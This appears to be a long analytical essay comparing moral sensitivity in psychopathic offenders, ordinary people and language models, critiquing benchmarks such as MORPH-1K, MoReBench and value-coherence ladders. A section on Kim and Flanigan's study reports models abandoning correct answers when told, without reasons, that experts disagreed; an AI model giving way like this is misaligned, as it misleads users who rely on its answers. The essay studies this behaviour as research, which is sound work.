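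In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 imprisoned offenders, with varying degrees of psychopathy, a list of wrongs. They told the offenders that half were wrong whatever the rules said, so that no one could look good by condemning everything equally. The total psychopathy score did not predict how well an offender sorted the list. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to infer that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong, which is weaker than concluding that they can.

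Finding no relationship is informative only if the study would probably have detected a real one. With 109 people, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.27 between psychopathy and performance at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A correlation of that size would account for only about 7 per cent of the variation in performance. The study therefore makes a large deficit unlikely, but it can't exclude a slight one.

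### What the forced choice changed

Telling the offenders that half of the wrongs were moral removed an incentive, but it also meant the test couldn't detect where an offender drew the line between moral and other wrongs. Suppose an offender rates hitting a stranger 9 out of 10 for badness and talking in class 6, and says that anything above 5 is wrong no matter who allows it. On Blair's version, he would condemn both and seem unable to tell them apart. On the new version, he would put the worst half of the list in the moral category and might get a perfect score, because his ranking is normal even though he draws the line in an unusual place.

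Ranking wrongs by seriousness is also different from recognizing which of them an authority could permit. Levy points out that pinching someone hurts, but is probably less serious than parking across the entrance to a motorway at rush hour. Someone who sorted by seriousness would get that pair the wrong way round, so pairs like it would be good for testing which of the two a person is doing.

Levy's main objection is that Aharoni and colleagues changed the question. Blair had asked his participants what they thought, whereas Aharoni and colleagues in effect asked which acts normal people consider wrong even without a rule against them. Offenders could answer that without sharing the view, just as an anthropologist can predict which acts a society will condemn without condemning them herself. Levy also thinks that telling the offenders how many wrongs belonged in each category helped them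 sort the wrongs, by giving them a "cognitive scaffold".

Two of the detailed results fit his objection. Intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in performance, as one might expect if the offenders were working out how other people use moral words. This is weak evidence by itself, because intelligence helps with most tests. The second result is stronger evidence. Offenders with higher scores on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did worse, although the total score made no difference. Blair's theory is about emotion, so the deficit he reported may have shrunk without disappearing.

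A further study could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Some offenders would give their own opinion and others would predict what most people think, and only half of each group would learn how many of the wrongs were moral. If everyone answered anonymously, they would have little reason to pretend. Levy would be right if the most psychopathic offenders did badly only when they gave their own opinion.

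### Sorting wrongs without minding them

Levy thinks that a psychopath who passes the forced-choice test may be what philosophers call an amoralist, someone who knows what the moral rules are but doesn't accept them. He argues that such a person lacks moral knowledge in the plainest sense, because nobody can know something without believing it. He predicts that psychopaths with no reason to impress anyone would deny that some moral rules bind them.

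*Beyond Trolleyology* comes close to testing this. Researchers gave moral dilemmas to American online workers with different levels of psychopathy, and asked some whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits have different personal standards and also a somewhat different understanding of society's. Levy's distinction therefore matters, but psychopaths may not fully have the knowledge of other people's views that he attributes to them.

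Even if an offender sincerely believes his answers, he may not be motivated to act on them. He gives up nothing by sorting a list, so the task can't show whether he would refrain from hitting someone who annoyed him. The shepherd in Plato's story killed the king, though he could presumably have put that act in the right category.

*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports a study in which 102 students read ten moral dilemmas and said whether an action was acceptable and whether they would do it. Those with stronger psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, were more likely to say they would do what produced the greater benefit, but no more likely to call it acceptable. The students were only predicting their own behaviour, but the pattern suggests a weakness in practical competence rather than in judgement.

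Cima and colleagues also found that psychopathic offenders' verdicts on moral dilemmas matched those of other offenders and healthy people, according to *The Association Between Callous–Unemotional Traits, Externalizing Problems, and Gender*. They suggested that psychopaths know right from wrong by society's standards but fail to act on that knowledge. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) mention that mixed findings in this field have led to talk of a "puzzling dissociation" between normal moral knowledge and abnormally immoral behaviour.

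Part of the failure may reappear under a more specific test. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles and aren't designed to isolate judgements about causing distress. When the researchers tested those judgements separately from ones about physical harm, psychopathic traits did affect the answers. Levy also cites studies in which psychopaths scored lower on harm and fairness but normally or almost normally on authority, loyalty and purity.

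Blair's result therefore no longer supports the broad claim that psychopaths can't tell moral wrongs from conventional ones. It remains quite plausible that they have a narrower deficit in responding to other people's distress. On the sensitivity account, that deficit would be serious because distress is relevant in so many cases.

### Twelve cases full of irrelevant detail

In their 2025 experiment, Kilov and colleagues used only 12 cases, in which they hid relevant features among irrelevant details. They asked six models, some ordinary people and some professional philosophers which features mattered. Another 586 people then compared the answers two at a time and chose the better one.

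A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turned these choices into a score, β, for each model. The ordinary people's answers have a score of 0, and the score converts into a probability:

probability that an assessor prefers the model's answer to the ordinary person's = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35, so assessors would prefer its list of features about 41 per cent of the time. The figures for the other two models that did significantly worse than people, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek Chat, are about 45 and 47 per cent. In the researchers' earlier experiment with published cases, Claude's figure was about 53 per cent, so its decline is real but modest. The remaining three models did not differ significantly from people even on the new cases.

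The human answers also had an advantage, because the researchers collected several for each case and kept the best one, but used each model's first answer. If a model and five people wrote equally good answers on average, and everyone agreed about which answer was best, the best human answer would beat the model's five times out of six. The models therefore fell below the best of a handful of people, which is a higher standard than a typical person. This selection can't explain why the models' results got worse, since the researchers had made it in the earlier experiment too.

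The philosophers did no better than the ordinary people, although the researchers had picked out the philosophers' best answers as well. Philosophers may have no special skill in noticing what matters, or assessors recruited online may be unable to recognise that skill. If the assessors can't recognise it, their preferences are a doubtful measure of the models' skill too.

### Stories that have nothing to do with the case

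In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put the irrelevant material before the case instead of inside it, and looked at verdicts. They chose 30 short stories and 30 pictures, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They left out anything upsetting enough to excuse a person from ordinary duties, such as a death in the family. They gave models moral questions with and without these distractors and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer. They tested the stories on GPT-4.1 and three small models.

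In the ambiguous cases from Scherrer and colleagues' collection, the stories moved the probability of an answer by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. That might be excusable, since a close decision is easily changed. The effect on clear cases, such as whether to help or ignore a hit-and-run victim, is more worrying. In these cases, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 points less likely to choose the right action, on average.

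Most of that drop was not due to the story's unpleasantness. In every model, an unpleasant story lowered the probability of the right action by at most 9 points compared with a neutral one, so a neutral story must have lowered it by about 20 points in Llama. Small models often handle the format of a question badly, as Oh and Demberg found when they relabelled the options, and a paragraph of unrelated text may have disrupted Llama's answers.

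Confusion is a less convincing explanation for Gemma 3 4B, because the unpleasantness of the story clearly mattered when the model judged other people's conduct. An unpleasant story raised the probability of the verdict "wrong" by 48 points compared with no story, and by 53 points compared with a neutral one.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and allowing Qwen3 4B to reason before answering made little difference. In one case, its reasoning included the idea that trouble with a dirty roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, which could influence the user's decision. This concerns what someone is likely to do rather than what they ought to do, so part of the effect may come from misunderstanding the task. Shaw and colleagues also leave open whether the stories affect only moral answers. Putting the same stories before geography questions would help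 settle this, since trouble with unrelated tasks is one sign of a performance error.

### A thousand cases and eight newer models

Four of the five researchers behind the 2025 experiment then carried out the larger test that Lazar describes. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues introduced MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 cases that GPT-5.4 wrote to their instructions, in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026). They asked eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 itself, to list the morally relevant features of each case. They gave the models a clean version of each case and several noisy ones, which added one of Shaw and colleagues' stories, irrelevant details within the case, or an unrelated chat before it.

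The researchers relied on earlier studies to show that models do well on clean cases, and reasoned that a model sensitive to the relevant features should list the same ones when the case is noisy. They therefore tested the lists for invariance, and nobody judged whether the lists were right. To compare two lists, a program turned each feature into a series of numbers representing its meaning, matched it with the most similar feature on the other list, and averaged the similarities. A perfect match scored 1. The researchers also compared lists for 500 pairs of unrelated cases to find out what a bad score looks like. These lists scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, which the researchers treated as a floor.

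Lists for clean and noisy versions of the same case scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on average. The number of features changed significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise. The researchers concluded that noise affects how finely a model divides up its answer more than the answer's moral content. As a check, they tried a model with only half a billion parameters. Its scores fell to or below the floor in several conditions, so the measure can detect a gross failure.

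The floors also help address a worry the researchers raise, that a model could be perfectly invariant without being sensitive to anything if it listed honesty, harm and fairness for every case. Such a model's lists would be as similar for unrelated cases as for two versions of one case, but these eight models' lists were less similar for unrelated cases.

A score of 0.85 is harder to judge. Models word their answers differently each time, so even two lists for the same clean case would score below 1. The noise made almost no difference if two such lists would score 0.86, but a considerable difference if they would score 0.95. The researchers could have checked this, because they collected three answers to every version, but they merged the answers and report no comparison between the clean ones.

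An average can also hide the loss of a crucial feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of a clean case, and their best matches on the noisy list have an average similarity of 0.86. If the noise made the model overlook one feature completely, that feature's best match might fall to 0.60, but the average would fall only to about 0.83. The model could therefore miss that a patient was in pain and still score far above its floor. The researchers accept that the changes in the number of features might reflect moral differences too fine for their measure to detect.

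MORPH-1K also differs from the 2025 test in its wording, not only its size. The researchers had removed morally loaded words from the 2025 cases, but for MORPH-1K they favoured cases whose vocabulary was most strongly associated with moral concerns. In one case, Anika wants a paid agency to support her ageing relatives, instead of the family dividing up the work at its New Year ritual. The text ends with the question of whether respecting family structures is an obligation, or whether loyalty sometimes means revising inherited roles. The noisy version adds a ticking clock and a spoon tapping a glass, and a model doesn't need much discernment to see that loyalty is more morally relevant than these details.

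The improvement since 2025 might therefore come from better models, easier cases or a more lenient measure. Someone could find out which by giving the newer models the 12 old cases and asking people to compare the answers, as before.

### Whether a stable list answers a shifted verdict

The MORPH-1K researchers present their result as contradicting both Shaw and colleagues' result and their own earlier one. But they never asked for a verdict, and a model can list the same considerations twice and weigh them differently. Suppose a model gives slightly more weight to the unpaid work that Anika's family ritual imposes on women than to her father's wish to keep the ritual, but gives slightly more weight to his wish after reading about a foul smell. Its advice to Anika would be reversed, even though its two lists could be identical.

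One of Shaw and colleagues' own experiments suggests that something like this happens. They gave the models 250 quarrels from the internet forum that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, and asked for a verdict with brief reasoning. The distractors shifted the probabilities of some verdicts by as much as 28 points on average, yet the moral values the models invoked did not vary significantly. This evidence is rough, because the researchers sorted the reasoning into only five broad categories, such as care and fairness, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there was none. Still, it is the closest either study comes to measuring verdicts and reasons together.

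Stable lists therefore reasonably answer the 2025 finding, which was about picking out features, but they don't answer a finding about verdicts. The sceptic's position is also incomplete, because three of the four models that read Shaw and colleagues' stories were small, and GPT-4.1 showed consistently smaller effects than the others. The leading models of 2026 might hardly be affected. The two papers tested small models' verdicts and large models' lists, so settling the matter would require giving the eight MORPH-1K models the same stories and asking them what Anika should do.

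### Grading models by philosophers' criteria

Chiu and colleagues asked 53 experts in moral philosophy to write the criteria for MoReBench, with at least 20 for each dilemma. Each criterion has a weight, from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically detrimental. An answer gains points for meeting positive criteria and loses points for meeting negative ones. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets.

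The researchers mainly graded the reasoning that models produce before their final answers. The models met about four-fifths of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those for integrating different considerations logically. Ability in mathematics and programming did not predict a model's score.

These results look less bad beside the experts' own. For 30 of the dilemmas, experts wrote about 500 words of what they considered high-quality reasoning, which scored 0.53 on average. Other experts argued for the opposite conclusions and scored 0.55. The similarity of the two scores suggests that the criteria don't favour one side of a dilemma.

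The meaning of the 0.53 score is less clear. According to the paper's description, the worst possible answer should score 0, but its formula has a minimum of −1. The experts satisfied slightly more than half of the weighted criteria if the description is right, or slightly more than three-quarters if the formula is. Either way, philosophers who were trying to reason well fell far short of full marks, so a model that falls short isn't necessarily reasoning badly.

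### Asking the models to write the criteria

Zhu and Lazar had models write criteria themselves because they suspected that an ordinary answer doesn't reveal everything a model knows. When someone asks a friend for advice, the friend usually mentions a few points that seem important and leaves out many others that he could have listed. For 100 of the dilemmas, the same automated judge checked how much of the philosophers' content the models' criteria captured:

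| Model | Captured by its criteria | Score for its ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The gap between the columns is good evidence that the three leading models could identify considerations they left out of their answers. It was therefore a mistake to infer from a score of 70 per cent that these models were unaware of the other 30 per cent.

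Zhu and Lazar also blame the wording of the philosophers' criteria. They found 5,181 pairs of criteria in which a philosopher and a model had made the same or nearly the same point, and checked the same answers against both versions. The answers met the philosophers' version 81.4 per cent of the time and the models' version 89.4 per cent. Often the philosopher had added a requirement, such as saying how a consideration affects the overall reasoning. But the gap was 4 points in the pairs with the most similar content and 12 in the least similar, so some of the average 8-point gap probably comes from differences in content.

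The researchers then had GPT-5.4 find and rewrite criteria that were too closely tied to one line of argument, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. This altered 44 per cent of the 11,450 criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent. Both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the 13, but their scores rose about as much as the others', so the changes don't seem to have favoured them.

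The rewriting may have both corrected the standard and lowered it. MoReBench's instructions asked for criteria that most good answers would meet, but also for criteria specific to the dilemma. In the case of the boy who wants to read his sister's diary, a philosopher might require an answer to mention that she may stop confiding in him. A more general version might require only that the answer consider family relationships. That would allow more good answers to pass, but also more empty ones.

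### A test that small models pass

Two of the four small models captured more of the philosophers' content than Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the leading models were 15 percentage points ahead of the small ones in their ordinary answers, but only 3 points ahead in writing criteria. Two of the three leading models and two of the four small ones captured more than 85 per cent of the content, so a score above 85 per cent is only weak evidence that a model is a leading one, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.67 / 0.50 = 1.3.

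Zhu and Lazar accept the result as it stands. They suggest that models acquire their moral knowledge from their training texts, and that the later stages of training determine how well they use it in an answer. They may be right. A beginner and a grandmaster would both score full marks on a test of how the chess pieces move, and the test would correctly show that both know the rules.

The other possibility is that a list of criteria is easy to fill with headings that suit almost any dilemma. The measure counts how much of the philosophers' content a model's list covers and doesn't penalise padding, so making a list longer can't lower its score. Some of what the leading models added was also rather general. Of the 5,748 points that appeared only in the models' lists, Zhu and Lazar classed 2,559 as practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. The philosophers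 had more unique points than the models about effects on careers and reputations (152 against 85) and on institutions and the public (198 against 135).

A floor like the one in MORPH-1K would help to decide between these explanations. Someone could take the criteria a small model wrote for one dilemma and measure what share of the philosophers' criteria for an unrelated dilemma they capture. If that share was 75 per cent, capturing 85 per cent for the same dilemma would be unimpressive. If it was 20 per cent, the small models would deserve more credit than most people give them.

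The older test separated the models, but that alone doesn't show it was the better test. Chiu and colleagues warn that longer answers tend to meet more criteria, so part of the gap may be due to length. The older test also doesn't consistently separate large models from small ones. Qwen 3.5 9B, a newer small model, scored 72.4 per cent on the original criteria, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro with 71.6. The low scores of the four older small models may therefore reflect how their makers trained them to answer more than their size.

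However, the ordinary answers, unlike the lists, measure whether a model uses a consideration without being asked for it. This is part of moral sensitivity, so a model that names a consideration only on request has not fully shown that sensitivity. Similarly, a nurse who can name every sign of pain on a written exam may still walk past a man with a clenched jaw. Some omissions are harmless, because a good adviser leaves out what matters little. Others change the advice, and a total score doesn't distinguish between the two.

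Neither test checks whether a model gives each consideration the right weight. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method can't check whether a recommendation follows from the considerations behind it. Researchers could begin by having models assign weights to their criteria, then changing a fact to see whether the weights change. In the case of the woman who may give up her job to look after her father, his need for her care should weigh less once the model learns that her helpful brother lives next door. A model that had only learned which headings belong in a moral analysis would probably give the father's needs the same weight as before.

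## Failure across contexts and poor generalisation

In a family dilemma, a model may respond to a relevant fact by giving the father's needs less weight once it learns about the helpful brother. The same model might still miss an equivalent fact when asked which insurance claims to settle first. An agent generalises when it applies a capacity to cases unlike those in which it learned the capacity or an observer first noticed it. Failure to generalise causes problems for anyone relying on the agent, and it can also change how we should interpret its earlier successes.

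### Narrow competence and no competence

Suppose the nurse has an excellent record on her own ward and then moves to a ward for infants, where nobody ranks the patients on a whiteboard. Infants can't say that they are in pain, and she gets only five of her first ten decisions right. At least three hypotheses about her make different predictions:

| Hypothesis | Ordinary mornings, old ward | Alphabetical mornings, old ward | Infants' ward |
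|---|---|---|---|
| She responds to pain in anyone | 95% right | 95% right | 95% right |
| She responds to pain only in adults | 95% right | 95% right | 50% right |
| She copies the whiteboard | 95% right | 50% right | 50% right |

Five mistakes in ten practically rule out the hypothesis that she responds to pain in anyone. But they are equally probable whether she responds only to adults' pain or copies the whiteboard, so they don't favour either explanation. To tell the two apart, her manager has to check how she chose on the old ward on mornings when the whiteboard was in alphabetical order. If she chose well, she has a narrow but real competence. If she did no better than chance, her earlier success came from the whiteboard, and her mistakes on the infants' ward revealed a weakness she already had.

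A model's success within a familiar range of cases is evidence of a narrow competence if it continues when a cue that usually indicates the right answer stops working, even if the model fails outside that range. If the success ends when the cue stops working, it is not evidence of any competence. People often overlook this difference when a model fails on a new kind of question, and conclude that it never understood the old kind.

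People can also fail in a new context because they lack facts. Until the 1980s, many doctors operated on newborn babies with little or no pain relief, partly because they believed that babies hardly felt pain. Some of these doctors were no doubt careful about pain in adults. The nurse may not know that a baby in severe pain can go quiet. If an afternoon's teaching brings her up to 95 per cent, she lacked information about babies. But if she learns the signs and still treats the babies last, her sensitivity to pain does not extend to them.

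### Honesty in schoolchildren

*Studies in Deceit* (1928), by the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, is the classic study of how far a moral trait generalises. Hartshorne and May gave nearly 11,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in ways the children thought nobody would detect, in classrooms, at home, at parties and in games. In one test, children marked their own work with the answer key in front of them. In another, they could pocket loose change. In earlier tests reported in Time magazine, May gave 245 Manhattan pupils chances to cheat. Only 3 per cent cheated when teachers watched closely, but more did once the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention.

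Hartshorne and May found that the correlation between children's behaviour on one kind of honesty test and on another averaged only about 0.23. If half the children cheated on each test, a child who was honest on one would have about a 62 per cent chance of being honest on the other, compared with 38 per cent for a child who had cheated. Knowing that a child didn't steal was therefore little help in predicting whether she would lie. But when the researchers repeated much the same test about six months later, the correlation was nearly 0.8. Under the same assumption, a child who hadn't cheated with the answer key the first time would have about a 90 per cent chance of not cheating with it the second time.

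These children were fairly stable in one kind of situation and rather unpredictable across different kinds, which is what narrow competences would produce. The stability could also reflect ability rather than honesty, since a child who knows most of the answers has little use for an answer key in either spring or autumn. However, Roger Burton reanalysed the tests in 1963 and found that a single common factor accounted for somewhat more than a third of the variation, which suggests a modest general tendency to be honest or dishonest.

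### Seminarians in a hurry

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) tested whether people who were thinking about kindness would be kind. Students at Princeton Theological Seminary each prepared a short talk, either on the jobs that suit seminary graduates or on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a wounded man after a priest and a Levite have passed him by. An assistant then sent each student to another building to record the talk, telling some that they were already late, some that they should go straight over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

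Duke Chronicle (2014) reports that, of the 40 students in the analysis, five of the eight with time to spare helped (63 per cent), as did ten of the 22 told to go straight over (45 per cent) and one of the ten who thought they were late (10 per cent). The middle group was so large because the experimenters made a mistake in the random assignment. With groups this small, the exact percentages are unreliable, but if hurry made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between the late students and those with time to spare would occur only about 4 per cent of the time.

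The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference to whether students helped. That result has become famous, but it is weaker than the one about hurry. About 53 per cent of the students speaking on the parable helped, compared with 29 per cent of the others. As Anthony Greenwald objected in 1975, a study of 40 people can easily miss a real effect of that size.

It matters why the hurried students didn't stop. Darley and Batson's scale for rating help distinguished students who failed to notice that the man might be in need from those who noticed but offered nothing. Stanford SPARQ, a psychology centre, suggests that hurry works in both ways, by narrowing people's attention and by forcing them to choose between helping and their other goals. A student who didn't notice the man failed to recognise a reason, while a student who saw him and hurried on was more like Mary with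 her friend's book. Hurry is a poor excuse in either case, because a moral competence that people can exercise only when they have time to spare is narrow.

The result is still weak evidence about any particular student. Suppose a compassionate student in that much of a hurry would stop 20 per cent of the time, and an indifferent one 5 per cent. Walking past then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84, which hardly changes the odds that the student is compassionate. Stopping has a ratio of 0.20 / 0.05, or 4. When nearly everyone fails in a situation, we have reason to admire the few who pass, but little reason to think worse of the others. We also have reason to think that helpfulness in general is more fragile than we had supposed.

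### Doris's argument against broad traits

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*, the situationist movement took centre stage in psychology in the late 1960s and the 1970s. Situationists hold that people's circumstances usually explain their behaviour better than their character does. The philosopher John Doris turned this research against traditional ideas of virtue, most fully in *Lack of Character* (2002). His argument is roughly:

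1. If most people had broad traits such as honesty or compassion, they would show them across the varied situations that call for them.
2. Careful observation doesn't reveal that consistency, and small differences in circumstances, such as being a few minutes late, greatly change what people do.
3. So most people don't have broad traits.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* describes the traditional view that character traits are robust (they appear across different situations), stable (they last over time), and integrated (they fit together, so that someone with one virtue tends to have others). Doris rejects robustness and integration but accepts a good deal of stability. He thinks people have local traits, such as being honest with answer keys or brave at sea among friends. If those traits respond to what matters in the situations they cover, they are narrow competences.

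Seymour Epstein had already answered the psychologists on whom Doris relies. In 1979 he argued that a single act is a poor measure of a trait, much as a single question is a poor measure of someone's mathematics. When he recorded people's behaviour and feelings day by day, one day predicted another badly, but averages over about two weeks predicted each other well. The standard formula for averaging *k* tests that correlate with each other by *r* shows why:

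correlation between two such averages = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Hartshorne and May found an average correlation of 0.23 between their honesty tests. For nine tests, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 2.07 / 2.84, or about 0.73, so a child's average honesty over nine tests would be quite a good guide to her average over nine others. It would be a much worse guide to what she would do on one new test, where the correlation is only about 0.41.

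Doris can accept all of this. A child who is honest on six tests out of nine has a steady average, but "honest" usually means more than "honest two-thirds of the time", and the average doesn't show which situations she fails in. A bank hiring a thousand cashiers might reasonably be satisfied with averages, but a friend who is about to tell her a secret needs to know whether she keeps secrets.

Gopal Sreenivasan objected in 2002 that Hartshorne and May may have seen the situations differently from the children they tested. A child who pockets coins from an empty classroom may think of them as lost property, and a child who lies to keep a classmate out of trouble may think that loyalty matters more. Both may be acting consistently by their own standards. Sreenivasan concluded that a fair test should use clear examples of the trait, described as the subject would describe them, and should give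 the subject no good reason to act otherwise. By that standard, the low correlations Hartshorne and May found don't show that the children lacked a general disposition to be honest.

This objection is strong against some of the tests and weak against others. It is hard to think of a way a child could see an answer key that would make copying from it fair. On the sensitivity account, an unusual view of a situation can also be the failure itself. If a student sees a groaning man as a drunk to avoid, his behaviour may fit that view perfectly, but he has missed something that a more competent person would have stopped to check.

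Other defenders of virtue reply that it was always rare. Aristotle didn't think most people were virtuous, so he would have expected an experiment in which most people behave badly. The one hurried student in ten who helped might be the virtuous one. This reply protects the ideal, but the theory may still lose some of its appeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes the choice between moral theories as comparative, so a lack of empirical support may count against a theory without refuting it.

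The reply also makes it harder to infer competence from success. If only one person in 20 has a broad sense of fairness, a colleague with a long record of right decisions on familiar cases still probably lacks it, because people with narrow competences would have the same record. Ten right decisions out of ten in an unfamiliar setting, where a narrow competence would get half of them right, would raise the probability that she has a broad sense of fairness from 5 per cent to about 97 per cent.

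### Ladders of value

A language model is easier to test in this way than a schoolchild, because a researcher can give it thousands of related choices in an afternoon. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) did this in *Incoherent Values?* to challenge a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues, which had found that models' choices between pairs of outcomes were surprisingly coherent, and more so in larger models. Ajayi and colleagues tested whether the same preferences would hold up when they varied the outcomes.

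MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?* is an illustrated summary of a study in which researchers built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best. In one ladder, a person is happy for ten minutes, and the feeling ranges from a faint flicker of contentment to a happiness more intense than any before. The researchers compared every rung with the same 30 other outcomes, such as saving one alligator from death. For each comparison, they asked the model 20 times which outcome it preferred, switching the order of the two options halfway through. If a model prefers mild happiness to saving the alligator, it should also prefer intense happiness. But at two points on the ladder, one model, GLM-4.5 Hybrid, became less likely to choose the happiness as the happiness grew stronger.

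Lazar describes the score as the proportion of cases in which a model violated this order. The figures run the other way, since the paper defines the score as the proportion of the 3,000 comparisons per model in which the preference never fell from one rung to the next. A higher score therefore means more coherence:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
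| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

The average score across all 16 configurations was 59.5 per cent. Letting a model reason before answering improved the score in five of the six pairs. Model size did not reliably predict the score, since GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini both with and without reasoning.

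Sreenivasan's objection has less force here, because the models agreed with the researchers about the ladders. When they compared two rungs directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. But the score is strict, because a ladder has six steps and a single fall at any of them fails the whole comparison. If falls were independent, an average of 59.5 per cent would correspond to a fall at only about 8 per cent of the steps, and Opus's 80.1 per cent to a fall at fewer than 4 per cent.

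In another respect the score is too lenient, because a preference that never changes never falls. A model that ignored the ladders and always chose the same option would score 100 per cent. Sometimes an unchanging preference is correct, because no ten minutes of happiness is worth a human life. Still, Opus's win rates stayed notably flat on average, and with reasoning on, only 58.0 per cent of its comparisons showed a statistically significant rise, the lowest share of any configuration. The test therefore measures freedom from contradiction better than sensitivity. Opus also wrote the ladders, which may have helped it a little.

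Scores differed more by topic than the overall averages suggest. On life and species, the models averaged 68 per cent without reasoning and 89 per cent with it. On personal freedom they averaged 38 and 39 per cent, and on religion 40 and 43. Lazar explains this by how the models are trained. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, can imitate a vast number of characters, and later training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, dominant. He suggests that this character's values may be coherent on topics close to that later training but give way to the base model's incoherent mix on topics further from it.

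If Lazar is right, the models have learned something narrow but real. This hypothesis is untested, as he says himself. The evidence by topic is thin, since the final set contained four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and only one on religion. He also cites the 10.1 per cent score of GLM-4.5 Base, the only base model in the study. But the researchers scored it from its probabilities, not from repeated choices, so tiny dips that would have disappeared in the other models' results could count as falls. The paper suggests instead that models are incoherent about religion and freedom because the people who wrote their training texts disagree about those topics. Researchers could test the two explanations by building ladders on subjects that later training rarely covers but nobody disputes, such as the comfort of farm horses. Lazar's hypothesis predicts low scores there,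 while the paper's explanation predicts high ones.

The study also has limited bearing on morality, because the models chose which state of the world they would prefer, and 29 of the ladders concerned American politics and 15 concerned personal finances.

### Pressure on factual and moral questions

A capacity can also fail to carry over from one subject to another. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) gave nine older models 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two possible answers. They then repeated the questions, adding a claim, without reasons, that leading experts or nearly everyone asked had chosen a particular answer. That answer was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

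On factual questions, more capable models, as measured by factual accuracy, were better at resisting misleading notes. The rank correlation between accuracy and giving way to the notes was −0.78 on factual questions but +0.03 on moral ones, where capability made no visible difference. GPT-4o abandoned a right answer 6.4 per cent of the time on factual questions and 13.1 per cent on moral ones.

The models also treated helpful and misleading notes differently only when the question was factual. On factual questions, a helpful note corrected 40.2 per cent of wrong answers on average, while a misleading one overturned 31.8 per cent of right ones. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8 and 37.1 per cent. Kim and Flanigan call this failure on moral questions "directional blindness" and conclude that greater capability is unlikely to fix it.

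Before anyone applied pressure, the models matched the official answers to the moral questions only 50.3 per cent of the time, which is about chance, so their results under pressure don't show a striking failure to generalise. GPT-4o scored 48.6 per cent. Albrecht and colleagues had reported a score above 90 per cent for GPT-3, an older model, on one part of the same collection, with solved examples in the prompt. The other parts may be harder, but the new versions of the questions may also have obscured the models' ability or made the official answers unreliable. Even on questions where at least seven of the nine models agreed, their answers matched the official ones only about 51 per cent of the time.

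If a model's answers are unrelated to the official ones, its "right" answers match only by chance. A note meant to change a "right" answer will then succeed about as often as one meant to change a "wrong" answer. Nearly equal rates were therefore to be expected, whatever the models would do with moral questions they could answer.

The more capable models were no steadier than the weaker ones on these moral questions when someone claimed, without argument, that experts disagreed with them. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning raised the share of "right" moral answers that models abandoned from 37.1 to 50.7 per cent. Anyone repeating the experiment could start with moral cases that the models answer correctly nearly every time. If capable models gave up those answers as readily as weak ones did, their ability to resist pressure on factual questions would have failed to carry over to moral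 ones.

### Ranking wrongs

An agent that weighs one wrong against another should be able to rank them. If it thinks injury is worse than betrayal, and betrayal is worse than disrespect, it should think injury is worse than disrespect. Philosophers and economists call such preferences transitive. Wasson and colleagues published a test of transitivity in November 2026, using the pairs of wrongs whose order often affected the models' rankings. They had 60 groups of 21 choices to examine.

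In 36 of the 60 groups, a model's choices weakly fitted a single ranking of the seven moral principles, meaning that it favoured the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time in every pair. It did so at least nine times in ten in only eight groups, six of which were GPT-5.2's.

The 60 per cent result is far above chance, although Wasson and colleagues present it as poor. Seven items have 5,040 possible rankings, while 21 two-way choices can turn out in 2,097,152 ways, so random choices would produce a consistent ranking about once in 400 attempts. The models' choices clearly followed some pattern, but it need not have been a moral one, since a model that always condemned the longer sentence would also produce a consistent ranking. The researchers accept this, and treat a consistent ranking as necessary but not sufficient for weighing moral values.

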